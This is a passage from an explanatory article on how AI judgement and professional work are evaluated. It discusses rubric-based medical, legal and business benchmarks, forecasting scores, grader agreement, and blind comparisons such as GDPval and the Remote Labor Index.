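The 77% therefore measures how well researchers agree on the easiest choices. A research manager choosing between the last two candidates for a grant is usually comparing proposals of similar quality. The benchmark contains few such pairs, so we can't infer from the 77% that people would beat a model on them by the same margin.

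Adding questions that divide experts would make the test worse at ranking models. The study of chest X-rays by Elangovan and colleagues found that the gap between radiologists and a model almost disappeared on the images that divided experts. If researchers agree with each other only about half the time, a model with excellent judgement and a model that guesses will both score near 50%. Clear cases are the right ones for detecting incompetence, but success on them does not prove good judgement on hard ones.

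### Citations as a verdict on research

Research proposals have an advantage over many other judgement questions because people sometimes carry them out. A benchmark can then use the outcome as its standard instead of asking a panel.

Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *TastyBench*, used citations. They collected 200 papers from early 2024 on training language models by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good outputs. They kept 38 that proposed ways to improve mathematics, coding and reasoning. For each paper they fitted a straight line to its total citations over the first 15 months:

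citations(*t*) = *a* + *bt*

Here *t* is the time in months and *b* is the rate at which a paper gained citations. A paper that went from 5 citations to 65 over 15 months would have a *b* of about 4. The answer key ranked the papers by *b*.

A language model then saw summaries of two papers without their results and chose the more promising project. The researchers repeated this for many pairs and used Elo, the rating system from chess, to turn the wins and losses into a ranking. A model's score was the correlation between its ranking and the citation ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly, even when the instructions told them that only citation growth mattered.

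*TastyBench* lists the weaknesses of its method. Citations may reflect the authors' fame or access to computing power as much as the quality of the idea. Every paper in the set had also succeeded enough to appear and collect at least 20 citations, so the test can't show whether a model recognises an idea that will fail, just as a bank's repayment records can't show whether the borrowers it refused would have repaid. Nobody measured how well people do on the task, so a low score may only mean that citations are hard to predict from a summary.

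Expert panels and citation counts can also rank the same papers differently. Cortes and Lawrence found almost no link between the review scores of accepted NeurIPS papers and their later citations. If that holds more widely, a model that learns what reviewers favour will do little better than chance at predicting citations, and vice versa. We would then need other grounds for deciding which is the better measure of research quality.

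### Predicting what researchers will do next

In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), models read a collection of papers that ends in 2025 and write research proposals. The benchmark scores the proposals by how closely they match what whole research communities went on to publish in 2026. Six models produced more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas. The models matched the communities in broad directions but fell far behind them in concrete approaches.

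This method covers many more ideas than a panel could read. It also avoids the problem of fame, since matches with obscure papers still count. But it rewards a model for predicting what researchers will do rather than what they should do. A model that proposed an excellent experiment nobody else thought of in 2026 would get no credit until somebody ran it, while a model that predicted a fashionable dead end would score well.

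### Running the experiment

A more direct test is to let the model run its experiments and measure the results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) does this with eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test decides which experiments to run and interprets the results. A separate AI agent writes the code, and it is the same agent for every model so that differences in programming skill do not affect the score. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or after 120 hours in total.

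Sherburn measures judgement by how much computing it saves. If an expert needs 20 chip-hours to reach a result and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. The baseline was demanding because it counted only the best attempt on each problem from a group of 24 experts. The multiplier's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's advantage could be small.

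Even when a result can be measured, researchers still have to choose how to score it. The leading models have been doubling in ability about every three months since December 2025 when measured by the computing multiplier, but the doubling time is 14.6 months when measured by final score. One possible reason for the difference is that progress on a problem slows towards the end of a run. If an expert spends the last 20 hours on a tiny improvement, a model that is only slightly ahead on score can save half of the computing time.

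Baig and colleagues did not test Opus 5.5, so we can't compare its results on the two benchmarks. The benchmarks also measure different skills. In TasteVal the model has to find a good way to solve a fixed problem, whereas the choice of problem is a large part of what the researchers were judging in TASTE.

There is some evidence from another field that models are worse at choosing a problem than at designing a study. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. It is much easier to measure whether an experiment worked than whether it was worth doing, which may take decades to become clear.

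### Forecasts and the role of luck

Forecasting uses an outcome that everyone agrees on in advance, so the grader can mark every forecast once the result is known.

A common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. If the true probability is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is:

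*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first part of the result is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. The second part comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove. For an event with a 70% chance, the best possible expected score is 0.21, while an overconfident forecaster who says 90% can expect 0.25. Unlike the script concordance test, this method penalises exaggeration without rewarding people for playing safe.

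OpenAI has used forecasting to test judgement about biology experiments. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test called Bio-Probe, for which the company collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics. A model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the result will support the hypothesis. The estimates can be checked immediately because the academics have already done the experiments, and the model can't have learned the results from published papers.

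Twenty-one results are not many, though. Suppose every hypothesis has a 70% chance of being supported. One model correctly predicts 70% each time, and another always predicts 90%. If the experiments are independent, the overconfident model will get the better Brier score whenever at least 17 of the 21 hypotheses are supported, which happens about one time in five. With 100 experiments, its chance of getting the better score falls to about 1%.

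The same goes for a single decision. A surgeon may be right to recommend an operation with a 2% risk of serious injury, even if the patient is then injured. Grading the surgeon by that one result would mark good advice as wrong.

Forecasts also cover only part of most judgement questions. Researchers could ask doctors and models for the probability that the 70-year-old woman's thyroid tumour will grow by 3 millimetres within ten years. They would have to wait until 2036 to mark the answers, and they couldn't mark them if she had the tumour removed. Even if she waits and the tumour never grows, that won't settle whether avoiding the operation was worth ten years of scans and worry to her.

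## Can a rubric turn professional judgement into points?

Doctors who disagree about how to advise the woman with the small thyroid tumour may still agree on some of what a good answer should tell her, such as the risks of surgery and the need for regular scans. A rubric lists these things and gives each one a weight, and the grader checks the answer for them one at a time.

### Two points out of 15

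Suppose a doctor writes three criteria for marking answers to her question, "Should I have the tumour removed?"

| Criterion | Points | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Explains that she can have surgery now or wait and have regular scans | +10 | Yes |
| Explains that surgery can injure the voice nerve | +5 | No |
| Tells her she can stop having scans after a year | −8 | Yes |

The −8 criterion describes a fault, so an answer that meets it loses 8 points. This answer earns 10 − 8 = 2 points. A perfect answer would meet both positive criteria, avoid the fault and earn 15 points, so this answer scores 2/15, or about 13%.

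The grader needs much less judgement than before, because anyone who reads the answer can see whether it mentions the voice nerve. The doctor who chose the criteria and weights has already made most of the judgements. With a penalty of 4 instead of 8, the same answer would score 40%, and with a penalty of 10 it would score zero. An answer that told her to stop the scans and said nothing useful would score below zero.

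### 48,000 criteria for medical advice

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, applies this method to conversations about health. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop its 5,000 conversations, and physicians wrote the rubrics. The rubrics contain 48,000 criteria, or roughly ten per conversation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Each criterion has a weight between −10 and +10, and the language model GPT-4.1 decides which ones an answer meets.

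*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed how consistently physicians apply 34 of the criteria. The data cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. In 94% of cases, exactly two physicians decided whether the answer met the criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all cases. The developers report lower agreement between physicians than this implies, at 55% to 75%.

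Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so many cases were easy passes, and the overall disagreement rate of 22.5% understates how often physicians disagreed about failures. In 100 typical cases with two physicians each, 46 of the 200 verdicts would be "not met". About half of those 46 would come from cases where the other physician said "met" and would have given the model the mark.

Differences in how strictly physicians graded explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Missing information mattered more: physicians split on 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% when the only uncertainty was in the medicine and 13.2% when there was none. Benchmark writers could therefore reduce disagreement by giving more detail, although Borgohain and Mariathas found that these categories of uncertainty explained only about 3% of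 the variation.

Physicians' answers score lower than those of recent models. The Decoder reports that GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored physicians on HealthBench, although in September 2024 doctors could still improve on older models' answers. On the newer HealthBench Professional, physicians' answers scored 43.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 48.1%, according to Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 63.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 60.9% for Claude Fable 5 and 60.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

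GPT-6 Astra's lead of about 20 points over physicians doesn't mean that it is a better doctor. Physicians are used to giving advice in a few sentences to a patient who can ask questions, while under a rubric an answer earns points for everything it covers at once. OpenAI adjusts these scores for length, which should remove some of the models' advantage. OpenAI also built the benchmark, the grader and the highest-scoring model.

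### Law, finance and cancer care

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach for law and finance. For the benchmark, 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. The lawyers all had law degrees, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience.

Authors decided how serious each criterion was before giving it a number of points. Criteria that an answer must meet to avoid failing are worth 8 to 10 points, and optional extras are worth 1 to 3. Negative weights follow the same pattern, so an answer could lose points for discussing a section of the American tax code that has nothing to do with the case. Each criterion had to test one thing, without repeating another criterion, and include all the information a grader would need.

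Independent experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria they reviewed, but when two experts marked answers to 101 tasks, their kappa was 0.589. It seems easier to agree that a criterion belongs in the rubric than that an answer meets it, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because only kappa corrects for chance.

The best models in 2025 scored 51% in finance and 50% in law. They scored 39% and 37% on the harder half of the tasks, but Akyürek and colleagues chose those tasks because the same models had done worst on them. A lawyer who hadn't seen the rubric would probably lose marks too, so a score of 37% doesn't mean that a model is 37% as good as a lawyer.

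In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on the records of 405 patients with cancer of the upper throat. The tests covered six stages of care, from the first investigations to follow-up after treatment, and the models were given only what doctors would have known at each stage. The researchers used reusable templates to help keep the 17,688 criteria consistent across patients.

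Three specialists marked 108 answers, and pairs of them agreed on 84.0% of verdicts on average. Agreement was only 69.3% on whether the model had correctly assessed the patient's current condition, which includes judging whether the evidence is sufficient. Part of the difference arises because the criteria for this assessment allowed up to four verdicts, while the safety criteria allowed two. An automatic grader agreed with the specialists 80.1% of the time.

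The rubrics also revealed weaknesses that an overall score would hide. Across 30 models, scores for decision quality ranged from 57 to 95 out of 100 in diagnosis, but only from 9 to 56 in staging, which classifies how far a cancer has spread. Staging follows published rules, so it is closer to a settled question than much of the other work. In follow-up care, models rarely made a wrong decision but left out 30.4% of the decisions the rubrics required.

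### 413 decisions for executives

Arnal and colleagues marked answers in three different ways for EuroExec, their benchmark from August 2026. Its questions describe business situations in Europe and state a goal without suggesting how to reach it. Six models answered without tools or any other context. Two experts in the relevant field then graded each answer independently, without knowing which model had written it:

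- They scored it from 1 to 5 on subject knowledge, fit with local rules and customs, reasoning, communication and practicality.
- They gave full, half or no credit for each item on the question author's checklist.
- They ranked all the answers to the question in order of preference.

An answer "solved" the task if it averaged at least 3 on the five-part rubric and earned at least 60% of the checklist. Grading six answers to one question took about five hours, and the whole study took more than 4,000 hours.

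Claude Fable 5 solved 56.9% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 51.3%. The other four models ranged from 34.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 18.4% for Mistral Large. Models did best on communication and local fit, and worst on reasoning. The question authors wrote their own answers to 33 of the tasks. Two other experts graded each answer blind, and they judged the task solved in 92.4% of the gradings.

In one example, the head of a German grocery chain has to choose between opening 300 stores in northern Italy, starting a joint venture there, and investing mainly in Germany with a trial of 40 Italian stores. The model recommended the German option and gave reasons for rejecting the other two. The two evaluators disagreed sharply about the quality of the answer.

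| | Knowledge | Reasoning | Practicality | Communication | Local fit | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 of 8 |
| The other evaluator | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 of 8 |

The two gradings had average rubric scores of 4.2 and 1.8, but their checklist scores differed by only half an item. The task counted as unsolved under both gradings because neither checklist score was close to 60%.

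Over the whole benchmark, the correlation between two evaluators' rankings was 0.34. It was 0.35 for rankings derived from their rubric scores and 0.43 for rankings derived from the checklist. Arnal and colleagues measured correlation with Kendall's tau, which compares answers two at a time. Without ties, a tau of 0.34 means that the evaluators put 67% of pairs in the same order, and 0.43 means about 72%. Chance would give 50%.

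These disagreements largely averaged out over hundreds of questions. The ten harshest evaluators and the ten most lenient produced nearly the same ranking of the models. A company choosing between models can therefore rely more on these results than on one evaluator's opinion of one memo.

### The same forms, filled in by a model

Arnal and colleagues also had DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was not among the six models, grade every answer using the same three methods. Its rankings correlated with those of individual evaluators at 0.47 to 0.51, so it agreed with the evaluators more than they agreed with each other. But it exaggerated the differences between models. On the rubric, it gave Fable 5 an average of 4.54, while people gave it 4.14, and it gave Mistral Large 2.72, while people gave it 3.04.

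The researchers argue that this exaggeration produced the higher correlation. That probably isn't the full explanation, because Kendall's tau depends only on the order of the answers, which stretching the scores doesn't change. The automatic grader may have been more consistent than any one person. It may also have favoured the stronger models' general style and ranked the six models in a similar order every time. That ranking would match people's average preferences even if the scores depended little on the business plans.

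It also gave every model a lower checklist score than people did. For GPT-5.5, its average was 51.1%, compared with 58.4% from people. With a pass mark of 60%, a difference of that size could turn many solved tasks into unsolved ones, even if the ranking of the models stayed the same.

### How much of the experts' lead is real?

Fable 5 did worse on the 33 tasks that the experts also answered than on the full benchmark, so the fairest comparison uses only those tasks.

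| On the same 33 tasks | Experts' answers | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 92.4% | 39.4% |
| Share of the checklist met | 94.9% | 54.8% |
| Average on the five-part rubric | 4.33 | 4.04 |
| Ranked first of seven answers | 74.2% | 9.1% |

The experts solved more tasks mainly because they led by 40 points on the checklist. On the rubric, they led Fable 5 by 0.29, only slightly more than Fable 5's lead of 0.24 over GPT-5.5.

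The experts had an advantage on the checklist because they wrote it. The grocery chain's checklist includes investment costs for each of the next five years, broken down by component, but the question calls only for a one-page memo recommending an option. An author who thinks a yearly breakdown is essential will put it in both the checklist and the answer, while another good executive might leave it out. The benchmark also screened out questions that revealed what was on the checklist.

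A second advantage came from the way Arnal and colleagues chose the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, answered each question, and another model marked its answers against the checklist. If Haiku met more than 60% of the items on average over five attempts, the task's author had to rewrite the question, the checklist or both. Authors needed about 30 tries on average. One rejected checklist included items such as recommending exactly one country, and Haiku met 96% of it.

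The 60% limit is also the pass mark for solving a task, so the benchmark kept only questions on which Haiku's average was no better than a bare pass. Fable 5 still did well because it is much more capable than Haiku. But models may leave out many of the same things, and Fable 5's solve rate fell more steeply than other models' on the questions where Haiku scored lowest. The experts' answers went through no such filter. Because of the filter, the solve rates also don't measure how often models give good advice on ordinary business questions.

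The cancer study shows roughly how much it helps models to know what graders want. Zhang and colleagues kept the patients and rubrics the same but varied how they asked for advice. Compared with a focused question, a broad request lowered the average decision score of each of the 30 models, by a median of 10.5 points. A detailed request resembling a checklist raised scores by a median of only 2.2 points.

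If clearer instructions raised Fable 5's checklist score by 10 points, its average would go from 55% to 65%. Many more answers would pass, but Fable 5 would still be 30 points behind the experts. This is only a guess, because the two studies are very different.

The rankings are better evidence that the experts wrote better answers, since evaluators ranked their answers first 74% of the time. But the same evaluators also filled in the checklists, which may have influenced their rankings. The experts' lead is probably real, but 53 points is likely an overestimate. The researchers could test this by asking other experts in the same fields to answer the questions without seeing the checklists. Authorship would explain very little of the gap if these experts solved 90% of the tasks, and most of it if they solved 50%.

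### One author's list

*GAPS* (2025), a clinical benchmark, raises a similar problem with HealthBench. According to the paper, physicians chose and weighted HealthBench's criteria without a clear reason for ranking one above another, and nothing formally links the criteria to medical evidence. *GAPS* generates its own criteria from clinical guidelines. This makes the source of each criterion clear, but guidelines can conflict, as they do on whether the woman with the thyroid tumour may wait.

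An OpenAI chart suggests that individual authors' choices may matter a lot. GPT-4o scored 32.0% on the full HealthBench but 88.7% on a version using only criteria that at least two physicians had validated. For GPT-5 with extended reasoning, the scores were 67.2% and 95.7%. Some of the lost marks may have been for things that only one physician would have asked for. But the 34 shared criteria have to be general enough to apply to many conversations, which probably also makes them easier to meet.

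*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) measured how much scores change when a rubric is rewritten. A language model wrote three rubrics for each coding task, and an automatic grader marked the same 400 pieces of code with all three. Changing the rubric moved the scores about four times as much as marking again with the same one, so repeated marking alone would have greatly understated the uncertainty in these scores. We don't know whether rubrics by different human authors would vary more or less than three by the same model.

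A rubric can also penalise a good answer that takes an unexpected approach. In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model* (2026), Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo recommend crediting any valid approach that covers the same decisions. Their rubric scores seven areas, such as safety and the handling of uncertainty, from 1 to 5, alongside criteria for the particular case. This leaves more to the grader's judgement, and the researchers have not yet tested how well graders agree.

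A rubric can't list every possible mistake, so a memo that includes an invented Italian tax break loses no points for it if the rubric doesn't mention tax. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) studies rubric faults including missing criteria, redundant criteria and badly chosen weights. Redundant criteria can penalise the same omission twice. If two criteria worth 5 points each both require regular scans, an answer that omits the scans loses 10 points.

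General criteria can catch some mistakes that authors didn't foresee. Zhang and colleagues penalised claims that the patient's record did not support. With the detailed requests, decision scores rose for 28 of the 30 models, but scores for sticking to the record fell for 28 of them. If the rubric had covered only decisions, the detailed requests would have looked like an improvement, and the extra unsupported claims would have gone unnoticed.

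### Longer answers and fuller answers

A longer answer can meet more criteria, so rubrics may encourage models to write too much. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that, on one set of medical questions, answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average and scored 0.59 points more on the rubric.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) also found that longer answers to the same question scored higher, but attributed this to their covering more criteria. One model in the study wrote answers 2.3 times as long as another's, yet the two models' average scores were almost identical (0.875 and 0.868). These answers were only a few hundred characters long, so the result may not hold for a business plan. In EuroExec, though, length was barely correlated with either the rubric score (0.09) or the checklist score (0.11).

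Wordiness alone may earn few points, but covering everything on a checklist can make an answer worse. The grocery chain's checklist included the yearly investment costs, three to five risks with a remedy for each, a comparison of labour costs and five other items. All of that would be hard to fit into the required one-page memo. A supervisory board might reasonably prefer a page that made the main argument well.

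Some benchmarks now adjust scores for answer length. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) used a third of its open-ended questions to estimate how much scores rise with length. It then lowered the scores of longer answers and raised those of shorter ones, but kept any answer with a dangerous error at zero. This discourages padding, but it also lowers the score of an answer that is long because the patient's case is complicated.

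### Do graders become more consistent?

The best evidence that checklists make graders more consistent comes from EuroExec, where the same people marked the same answers using both a checklist and a five-part rubric. The correlation between two evaluators' scores was 0.52 on the checklist and 0.29 on the rubric. With the rubric, an evaluator who disliked an answer could mark it down on all five qualities, as happened with the grocery memo. That is harder to do when the evaluator is checking whether the memo includes a figure for labour costs.

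Specific criteria still leave room for disagreement. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compared two groups of physicians who marked the same answers and found substantial but uneven agreement. Borderline cases included answers that were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when the patient should seek emergency care. One physician may accept "see a doctor if it gets worse", while another may want the answer to list the symptoms that need an ambulance.

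Splitting a judgement into many parts also helps grading mistakes cancel out. Suppose a rubric has 16 criteria of equal weight, and a grader gets 15% of verdicts wrong, with mistakes that are independent and as likely to be generous as harsh. The typical error in an answer's score is then √(0.15 / 16), or about 10 percentage points. For the average score over 100 answers, the typical error is about 1 point. A missing criterion or a badly chosen weight can bias the scores, and that bias does not average out.

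Graders can also agree on points and still rank the work in the wrong order. *JudgmentBench* (2026) tested this with work that its researchers had prepared at different levels of quality. Direct comparisons between two pieces recovered the intended order more often than rubric scores did. But a comparison gives only a preference, so a hospital trying to improve a model would still need something like the cancer rubrics to find out that the model was getting the stage wrong.

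## What does a blind comparison with a professional's work show?

A grader may be able to tell which of two memos is better without being able to list everything that makes a memo good. In the blind pairwise comparisons described here, graders choose between a model's work and a professional's. A result such as "as good as an accountant's work" is easy to understand, but it depends on which tasks the researchers chose, how they count ties and which accountant did the work.

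### From one task to one verdict

OpenAI built the best-known test of this kind, which Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) describe in *GDPval*. Patwardhan and colleagues' *GDPval* poster (2026) shows one of the tasks. A concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write a guide to booking accommodation for new members, using a list of steps and some screenshots. The test then works like this:

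1. An experienced professional writes the request and supplies a finished piece of work.
2. The model gets the same request and files and produces its own version.
3. The researchers remove the names and give both versions to another professional in the same occupation.
4. The grader decides whether the model's version is better, as good or worse, and explains the choice in writing.

Each model attempted every task three times, and three people graded each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model across 220 tasks. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so testing one model can use about 2,000 hours of professionals' time. The repeats reduce the effect of one unusual grader or one lucky attempt, but the score still rests on only 220 tasks.

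### What to do with ties

A win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which the grader thinks the model's work is better than or as good as the professional's. According to Epoch AI, GDPval's public leaderboard reports both this figure and the rate of outright wins. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) gives three versions of the score:

| GDPval score | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Pro |
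|---|---|---|---|
| Wins or ties | 38.8% | 70.9% | 74.1% |
| Clear wins | 35.5% | 49.8% | 60.0% |
| No ties | 37.1% | 61.0% | 67.6% |

GPT-5.2 Thinking tied in 21.1% of its comparisons (the first row minus the second). Counting each tie as half a win gives 60.4% (49.8 + 10.6), which is close to the "no ties" figure.

The choice of whether to count ties with wins matters most when comparing models. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Thinking, the win-or-tie rate rose by 32 percentage points but the clear-win rate rose by 14, because ties rose from 3% of comparisons to 21%. GPT-5.2 Pro leads GPT-5.2 Thinking by 3 points in wins or ties and by 10 in clear wins.

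Ties also raise the win-or-tie rate a model needs to equal professionals. If two equally good accountants tie in 20% of comparisons, each wins 40%, so each has a win-or-tie rate of 60%. A model with a rate of 55% and the same share of ties would lose more often than it wins, yet it would be above the *GDPval* poster's parity line of 50%. GPT-5.2 Thinking was ahead of the professionals, winning 49.8% of comparisons and losing 29.1%.

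### From comparisons to a rating

With a dozen models to test, researchers often compare the models with each other and turn the results into ratings. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength *s*. The probability that A beats B is:

*P* = *s*ₐ / (*s*ₐ + *s*ᵦ)

If A's strength is 3 and B's is 1, A should win three comparisons out of four. Researchers choose the strengths that make all the observed results as likely as possible. They then convert them to the Elo scale, on which a lead of *d* points means:

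*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A competitor with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time, since 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56 and 1/1.56 is about 0.64. A 200-point lead raises this to 76%, and a 400-point lead raises it to 91%, or odds of 10 to 1.

The formula can predict the results of comparisons nobody has made. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time. This works only if one number describes each competitor well. A model that makes beautiful slides but poor spreadsheets may beat one rival and lose to another for reasons a single rating can't capture.

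Only the gaps between ratings are meaningful, so researchers have to fix one point on the scale. The Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance work, sets the professionals' work at 1,000. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600 for its own version of GDPval. A rating of 1,300 would therefore be 300 points above the professionals on the first scale and 300 points below DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the second.

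### GDPval's results

GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and estate agents. OpenAI chose the occupations from nine large sectors of the American economy, taking those in each sector that are done mainly on computers and have the highest total earnings. The professionals who wrote the tasks had at least four years' experience, and 14 on average. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average. OpenAI released 220 of the tasks, five from each occupation, and used them for the main results.

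In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons, and graders preferred the professional's work in the rest. GPT-4o, released 16 months before the study, won or tied about 12%.

Patwardhan and colleagues found that graders agreed with each other 71% of the time and with an automatic grader 66% of the time. These percentages include partial agreement. A win for the model scored 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, and agreement was 1 minus the difference between two graders' scores, so a tie against a win counted as half an agreement. For example, if two graders give the same verdict on 60 of 100 pairs, one calls a tie and the other picks a side on 22, and they pick opposite sides on 18, their agreement is 60 + 11, or 71%.

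The 82% agreement ceiling calculated earlier from the 71% figure assumed that graders never call ties, which is nearly true for GPT-5's comparisons but not for GPT-5.2's. The 71% is also an average over all the models. Agreement was highest for weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's, so graders probably agreed less often about the best ones.

Scores rose quickly after that. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported these win-or-tie rates in April:

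| Model | Wins or ties |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

OpenAI had said GPT-5.2's score came from "expert human judges", but it did not say who graded the April comparisons. With 220 tasks, the margin of error on GPT-5.5's score could be as much as 5 points either way, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported ratings from GDPval-AA v2, the version run by Artificial Analysis, instead of win-or-tie rates. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, three language models take turns judging, and professionals' work sits at about 1,000 on the scale. GPT-5.5's rating of 1,494 would then mean that it beats professionals 94% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 962 would put it behind them, at 45%, although its win-or-tie rate in April was 67.3%. Ties could explain the difference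 only if they made up about 45% of Gemini's comparisons in April. The judges and the software for running the models also changed, so the ratings don't continue the earlier series. In September, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra without a GDPval score in its results tables.

### The Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects, most of which they bought from freelancers who had already done the work. The projects include animated videos, 3D models of jewellery, floor plans, computer games and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some took more than 100 hours.

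Three graders each read the client's brief, look at the freelancer's work and then look at the AI's version. The AI passes if a majority judge that its version satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it. The graders know which version is the freelancer's, so the comparison is not blind.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, produced passing work on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in 46% of the AI's deliverables, missing or incomplete parts in 36% and corrupted or unusable files in 18%. One agent delivered an 8-second video when the client wanted 8 minutes. In other projects, houses looked different from one view to the next.

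The graders agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they graded reliably. Two people who each passed 2.5% of the work at random would agree 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. Better evidence comes from Mazeika and colleagues' checks on individual verdicts. They re-examined every pass, and two of them regraded 50 random comparisons and found no work that graders had wrongly rejected. Finding no errors in 50 comparisons is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 6%, so the true score could have been 8%, but not 40%.

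The index also shows that a single rating can be imprecise. Manus was rated 509, which is 491 points below the freelancer. The formula converts that gap to a 6% chance of beating the freelancer, but Manus won or tied 2.5% of the time. The estimate was probably off because the rating was also fitted to Manus's results against other agents.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 41.3% a year later, in November 2026, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Claude Fable 5.1. On a test of this size, Fable 5.2's margin of error is about 6 points, so chance does not explain its 20-point lead. Anthropic did not specify who graded the work. In 2025 the graders needed 11 minutes per comparison because most failures were obvious. Mazeika and colleagues expected graders to take longer and agree less as the work improved.

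### One model, 39% and 2%

In autumn 2025, GDPval suggested that AI was close to matching professionals, while the Remote Labor Index suggested that it could do almost none of their work. Both benchmarks tested GPT-5.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | Video, 3D models, design, games |
| Median time for the professional | 5 hours (220 public tasks) | 11.5 hours |
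| Does the grader know which is the professional's? | No | Yes |
| GPT-5 passes if | A grader prefers its work or calls a tie | Most graders think a reasonable client would accept it in place of the freelancer's |
| GPT-5's score | 38.8% | 1.7% |

The choice of tasks probably explains most of the difference. GDPval includes a lot of writing and analysis. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, and this lowered the agents' scores by design. Many of the projects they kept require an agent to see what is wrong with a moving picture or a 3D object, which the agents of 2025 did badly. Task length matters too, since models did best on the GDPval tasks that take a professional less than two hours.

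A freelance project also has to be complete, so an order for ten product images isn't finished if one is missing. A GDPval grader might still prefer an incomplete report if the professional's report was weaker elsewhere. GDPval's requests also spell out where to find the data and how to present the result. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what it needed.

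The different standards for passing explain less of the gap between the two benchmarks than they might seem to. On GDPval, a usable report counts as a loss if the professional's is a little better. Other experts reviewed the comparisons GPT-5 had lost and rated 29% of the losing work as unfit for use. In another 23% they thought GPT-5's work was better, and most of the rest was acceptable but weaker. GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons, so about 18% of its work was unfit for use (0.29 × 0.61), assuming its wins and ties were all usable. If GDPval had counted all work a client could use as a pass, GPT-5 might have scored about 80%, and the gap would have been even wider.

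Neither number was a good estimate of how much of the economy AI could automate. Both benchmarks leave out work that depends on talking to clients or colleagues, which is a large part of many jobs.

### Can graders tell who wrote it?

Removing the names doesn't make a comparison fully blind. Patwardhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person and Grok's responses sometimes identified it by name. They didn't edit these clues out, because that would have changed the work.

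Bias could have a large effect on the result if graders can tell which work is the AI's. Suppose a model's work is exactly as good as the professionals', but graders recognise it half the time and then always choose the human's. The model wins half of the comparisons in which they don't recognise it and none of the others, so its win rate is 25% instead of 50%. Graders who are impressed by AI would raise the win rate instead. Researchers could check for this by asking graders, after each verdict, which version they thought the AI had made.

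### Good layout and correct figures

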